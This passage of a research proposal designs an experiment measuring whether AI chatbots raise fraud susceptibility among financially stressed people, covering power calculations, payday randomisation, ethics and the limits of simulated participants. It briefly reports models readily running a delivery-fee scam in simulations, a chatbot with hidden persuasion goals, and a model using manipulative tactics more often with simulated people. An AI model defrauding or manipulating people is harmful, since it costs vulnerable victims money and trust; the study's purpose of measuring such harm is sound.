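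Researchers can follow up with participants after several weeks, even without the internet. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* describes an American study in which volunteers phoned 895 known fraud victims, warned some of them about fraud, and exposed them all to a mock fraud by phone two or four weeks later. In the proposed study, however, participants would have been told by then that the trading program was fake, so a second bad offer would measure the effect of that explanation as well as any lasting effect of the chatbot. The follow-up is more useful for testing whether people have become afraid of genuine offers and whether they remember how the bad one worked.

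The experiment would measure susceptibility but not exposure, because the researchers decide who sees what. Measuring exposure requires a study of everyday use, like the eight-week trial that Velez and colleagues ran with their own assistant.

### Using payday to isolate a shortage of cash

If stressed people respond more to the chatbot, the cause may be something that often accompanies stress, such as less schooling. As in the payday studies, researchers can randomly assign each person to hear the offers just before or just after payday. Those few days change how much cash people have without changing their schooling.

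Suppose AI raises acceptance of the bad offer by 10 points among financially secure people and by an average of 15 points among financially stressed people. The extra 5 points could arise in different ways.

| Points that AI adds among stressed people | Before payday | After payday |
|---|---|---|
| If the cause is a shortage of cash | 19 | 11 |
| If the cause is something more lasting | 15 | 15 |

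With 19 and 11, stressed people who have just been paid respond almost like secure people, so emergency cash or a delay before payment might protect them. With 15 and 15, neither is likely to help much, though the lasting cause could still be years of poverty.

The interviews have to take place within two or three days of payday. Many of Carvalho and colleagues' participants answered too early, so interviewers should phone on a fixed day. The analysis should keep people in their randomly assigned groups, even if they answer late.

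Street traders and casual workers have no regular payday, so the researchers could hire them for a week or two of simple work and pay some of them, chosen at random, a few days early, as Kaur and colleagues did with plate makers in India. The sum has to be large enough to matter, perhaps several days' wages. The others should get their money on the agreed date, so that nobody waits longer than promised.

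### How many people the study needs

The main comparison would be between the human-written advert and the chatbot that has no personal information. Suppose these are the true rates at which people accept the bad offer:

| Group | Share who accept (*p*) | *p* × (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, no AI | 20% | 0.1600 |
| Secure, AI | 30% | 0.2100 |
| Stressed, no AI | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Stressed, AI | 40% | 0.2400 |
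| Sum | | 0.7975 |

AI adds 10 points among secure people and 15 among stressed people, so the difference in effects is 5 points. The last column gives the variance of a yes-or-no answer, a measure of how much answers differ from person to person. With *n* people in each group, the standard error (typical chance error) of the difference in effects is √(0.7975 ÷ *n*).

For a result to be significant at the 5 percent level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of getting such a result, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors further away, or 2.80 in all. Setting 0.05 equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

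*n* = 2.80² × 0.7975 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 2,500

So the study needs about 2,500 people in each of the four groups, or 10,000 in total. Adding the third message, from the personalised chatbot, raises that to 15,000. If one in ten drops out before the follow-up, as in Burke and colleagues' study, the researchers should recruit nearly 17,000.

A much smaller study could show that AI persuades people. With 290 people in each group, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 10-point effect on secure people, and a better chance of detecting the larger effect on stressed people. But it would have only a 16 percent chance of detecting the 5-point difference between the two effects. Such a study would probably find that AI persuades both secure and stressed people, with no statistically significant difference between them, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that AI affects both equally.

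Even with 15,000 people, the study would probably miss a small difference in how much personalisation affects stressed and secure people. Suppose that personal details add 1 point among secure people, from 30 to 31 percent, and 3 points among stressed people, from 40 to 43 percent. Detecting that 2-point difference would take almost 18,000 people in each of the four groups. With 2,500 in each, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 5 points or more.

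The payday comparison splits the stressed groups in half, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 7 points or more between the effects before and after payday. A test of discernment, which compares answers to the good and bad offers, would need up to twice as many people as a test of the bad offer alone. It would need fewer if people who accept one offer also tend to accept the other.

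### Extra victims or odds ratios

The choice of scale can reverse the answer. Suppose the study instead produced these results for the bad offer:

| | Without AI | With AI | Extra acceptances per 100 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.25 |
| Stressed | 30% | 42% | 12 | 1.69 |

AI has a larger effect on the stressed group when measured by the number of additional people who accept, but a larger effect on the secure group when measured by the odds ratio. Both calculations are correct. The odds of accepting rise from 0.11 to 0.25 among secure people and from 0.43 to 0.72 among stressed people. To match the secure group's odds ratio of 2.25, AI would have had to raise the stressed group's acceptance rate from 30 to 49 percent.

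Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, tests for a difference in odds ratios unless researchers convert its results. Without that conversion, they could conclude from these figures that poorer people were less susceptible, even though there were more extra victims among them.

For questions about harm, researchers should report the percentage of people in each group who hand over money, with and without AI, and use the difference in percentage points as the main result. An increase of one point means that one more person in a hundred handed over money. Researchers can also report the odds ratio for comparison with other studies.

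An evaluation can then convert extra victims into losses. In the power calculation, AI added 10 points to the rate among secure people and 15 among stressed people. We assume that each victim of a real version loses $360 after refunds, as in the earlier example of Ann and Ben, and that secure people have $6,000 in savings and stressed people have $600.

| | Extra acceptances per 100 | Extra loss per person who sees the offer | Share of savings |
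|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 10 | $36 | 0.6% |
| Stressed | 15 | $54 | 9% |

Relative to savings, the harm that AI adds is 15 times as large for the stressed group. Greater susceptibility accounts for a factor of 1.5, and smaller savings for a factor of 10. If AI had added 10 points in both groups, the stressed group's loss would still have been 6 percent of savings, ten times the secure group's. An evaluation that measured only susceptibility would miss most of this inequality. For people with no savings, the researchers could report the loss as days of household spending.

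Figures for the other links in the chain from advert to loss have to come from surveys, banks and advertising platforms.

### Protecting the participants

No participant should lose money. Whoever accepts the trading program gets the full bonus back, and whoever accepts the savings match gets the extra 40 percent. Everyone receives a fair local wage for their time, whatever they choose. The bonus should stay below a day's income, so that a person with an overdue bill still feels free to refuse to take part.

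The proposed study has to deceive people for a day, because they must believe that the trading program is real. Telling them at the start that one of the offers is false would be more honest, but it would put them on their guard. Shen and colleagues faced the same problem when they studied a chatbot with hidden goals. An ethics board reviewed their study, and the researchers avoided extreme or illegal subjects and told each participant the chatbot's hidden goal at the end. The consent form in the proposed study could truthfully say that the researchers will withhold some information until the last session.

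The explanation afterwards has to be clear to people who read little. Akbulut and colleagues used a video, a written text and a mandatory quiz. An interviewer could give the explanation and quiz aloud in the person's own language, and make clear that many people accept such offers. The explanation should also point out what made the savings match trustworthy, or participants may leave warier of all offers.

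Personalisation raises a privacy problem, since a list of people with debts would be valuable to a fraudster. The chatbot needs only a few broad facts about each participant. The researchers should store names and phone numbers separately from answers about money, and delete the contact details after the follow-up.

Publishing the results could help fraudsters choose which promises to make to whom. A table might show, for example, that promises of weekly income work best on indebted parents and promises of early retirement work best on older savers. Fraudsters can already test adverts on real people, so secrecy gives limited protection, but a free, tested list would save them time and money. But other scientists can't check a study whose materials are secret, and regulators need to know who is being harmed.

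As a reasonable compromise, researchers could publish the size of the effects in each group, the questionnaires, the two offers and the analysis code. They would withhold the chatbot's instructions, its most successful conversations and any ranking of appeals by type of person. Other research teams and regulators could apply to see the withheld material.

### Simulated participants

A study of 15,000 people, many of them interviewed at home, would be expensive. A language model can play thousands of poor and rich customers in an afternoon, without putting real people at risk. Some researchers already test scams this way. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested ten models, with the same model playing both sides of each conversation: a seller who offers a free item and pockets the delivery fee, and a buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 61 percent of 1,200 conversations, and running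 both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment.

This is good evidence that models will run such a scam cheaply enough to make even people with $20 worth a fraudster's time. But it can't show which people would fall for the scam. Squire wrote four buyer characters, from credulous to guarded, and only the guarded one resisted. Each character's gullibility depended on the description and on how the model portrays such a person. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also had models play both sides, acknowledges that its simulated targets may not behave like vulnerable people.

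The evidence for using simulated people comes from studies that compare models with real participants. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), simulated people reproduced the overall finding of all three experiments on individuals and the direction of the effect in five of six comparisons between groups. An evaluation of unequal harm would also have to estimate how much more AI persuades one group than the other, because it probably persuades both financially stressed and financially secure people.

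Simulations estimate the size of effects poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 messages about climate change. Three language models received each person's profile, including household appliances and perceived social status, and predicted that person's answers. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of simple statistical models fitted to human data. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points out of 100, twice the error of the statistical models. Unless such errors were the same for both groups, they would obscure a 5-point difference between the groups.

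The errors were largest for what people did, rather than what they believed. Among real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly related to effort on a task that led to tree planting (a correlation of 0.11). In one model's simulated data, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.75, depending on the prompt. A model that ties action too closely to belief would predict Ben's behavior poorly, because he may doubt an offer and accept it anyway. Making the simulated answers look more realistic doesn't solve the problem. When Li and Ji showed the models examples from similar people, the answers moved closer to the real ones, but one model's error in estimating how the messages affected action rose from 8 to 44 points.

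Simulated answers can also misrepresent differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared answers from four models with two large surveys. The models exaggerated gaps between demographic groups two- to fourfold, and sometimes produced large gaps where real people had almost none. For example, political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. The study measured gaps in opinions, not in how people respond to a message, but a model that stereotypes poor people could easily invent a difference in susceptibility too.

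More personal information helps only a little. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulated copies of real Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the copies and the people. The average correlation between a person's answers and the copy's was 0.20. The copies were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education, so they would be least reliable for the people who matter most here. They also tended to answer factual questions correctly where real people got them wrong, so a simulated Ben might notice the missing licence every time.

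Persuasion is somewhat easier to predict after a real conversation. Shen and colleagues gave four models transcripts of people talking to a chatbot and asked how far each person's belief had moved. The models' estimates correlated with the actual change at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little consistent difference. Tools that look for manipulative language did much worse, with correlations mostly near zero, so counting a chatbot's manipulative tactics can't replace measuring what people do.

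Many of these tests used small or older models. Newer ones may do better, though the copies did not improve when Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain why models that matched human results in earlier experiments may still be wrong in a new one. They cite a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where humans showed none. Simulating participants with models is therefore risky when the true effect might be zero.

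A safer method combines simulated and real participants:

corrected result = result in a large simulated sample + (real result − simulated result, for the same people)

Suppose a large simulated sample puts the difference in AI's effects at 13 points. For the people who actually took part, the simulation predicts a difference of 12 points, but the measured difference is 5. The simulation is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 13 − 7, or 6 points. This method uses the real participants' results to remove the simulation's bias, and including simulated participants can reduce the chance error.

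The saving depends on how closely the simulation's predictions correlate with individuals' actual results. In the best case, the share of participants saved is the square of that correlation. A correlation of 0.20 would save 4 percent, so the study would need 9,600 people instead of 10,000. A correlation of 0.70 would save about half.

For now, simulated customers are most useful for testing the study before it begins. They can reveal confusing questions and show whether the chatbot breaks its instructions or makes promises the researchers didn't intend. These tests need some caution, since Akbulut and colleagues found that DeepMind's model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones. Before replacing poor participants with simulated ones, researchers would have to show that models correctly predict how AI's effect varies with savings and debt, by checking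 the predictions against results from a human study like this one.
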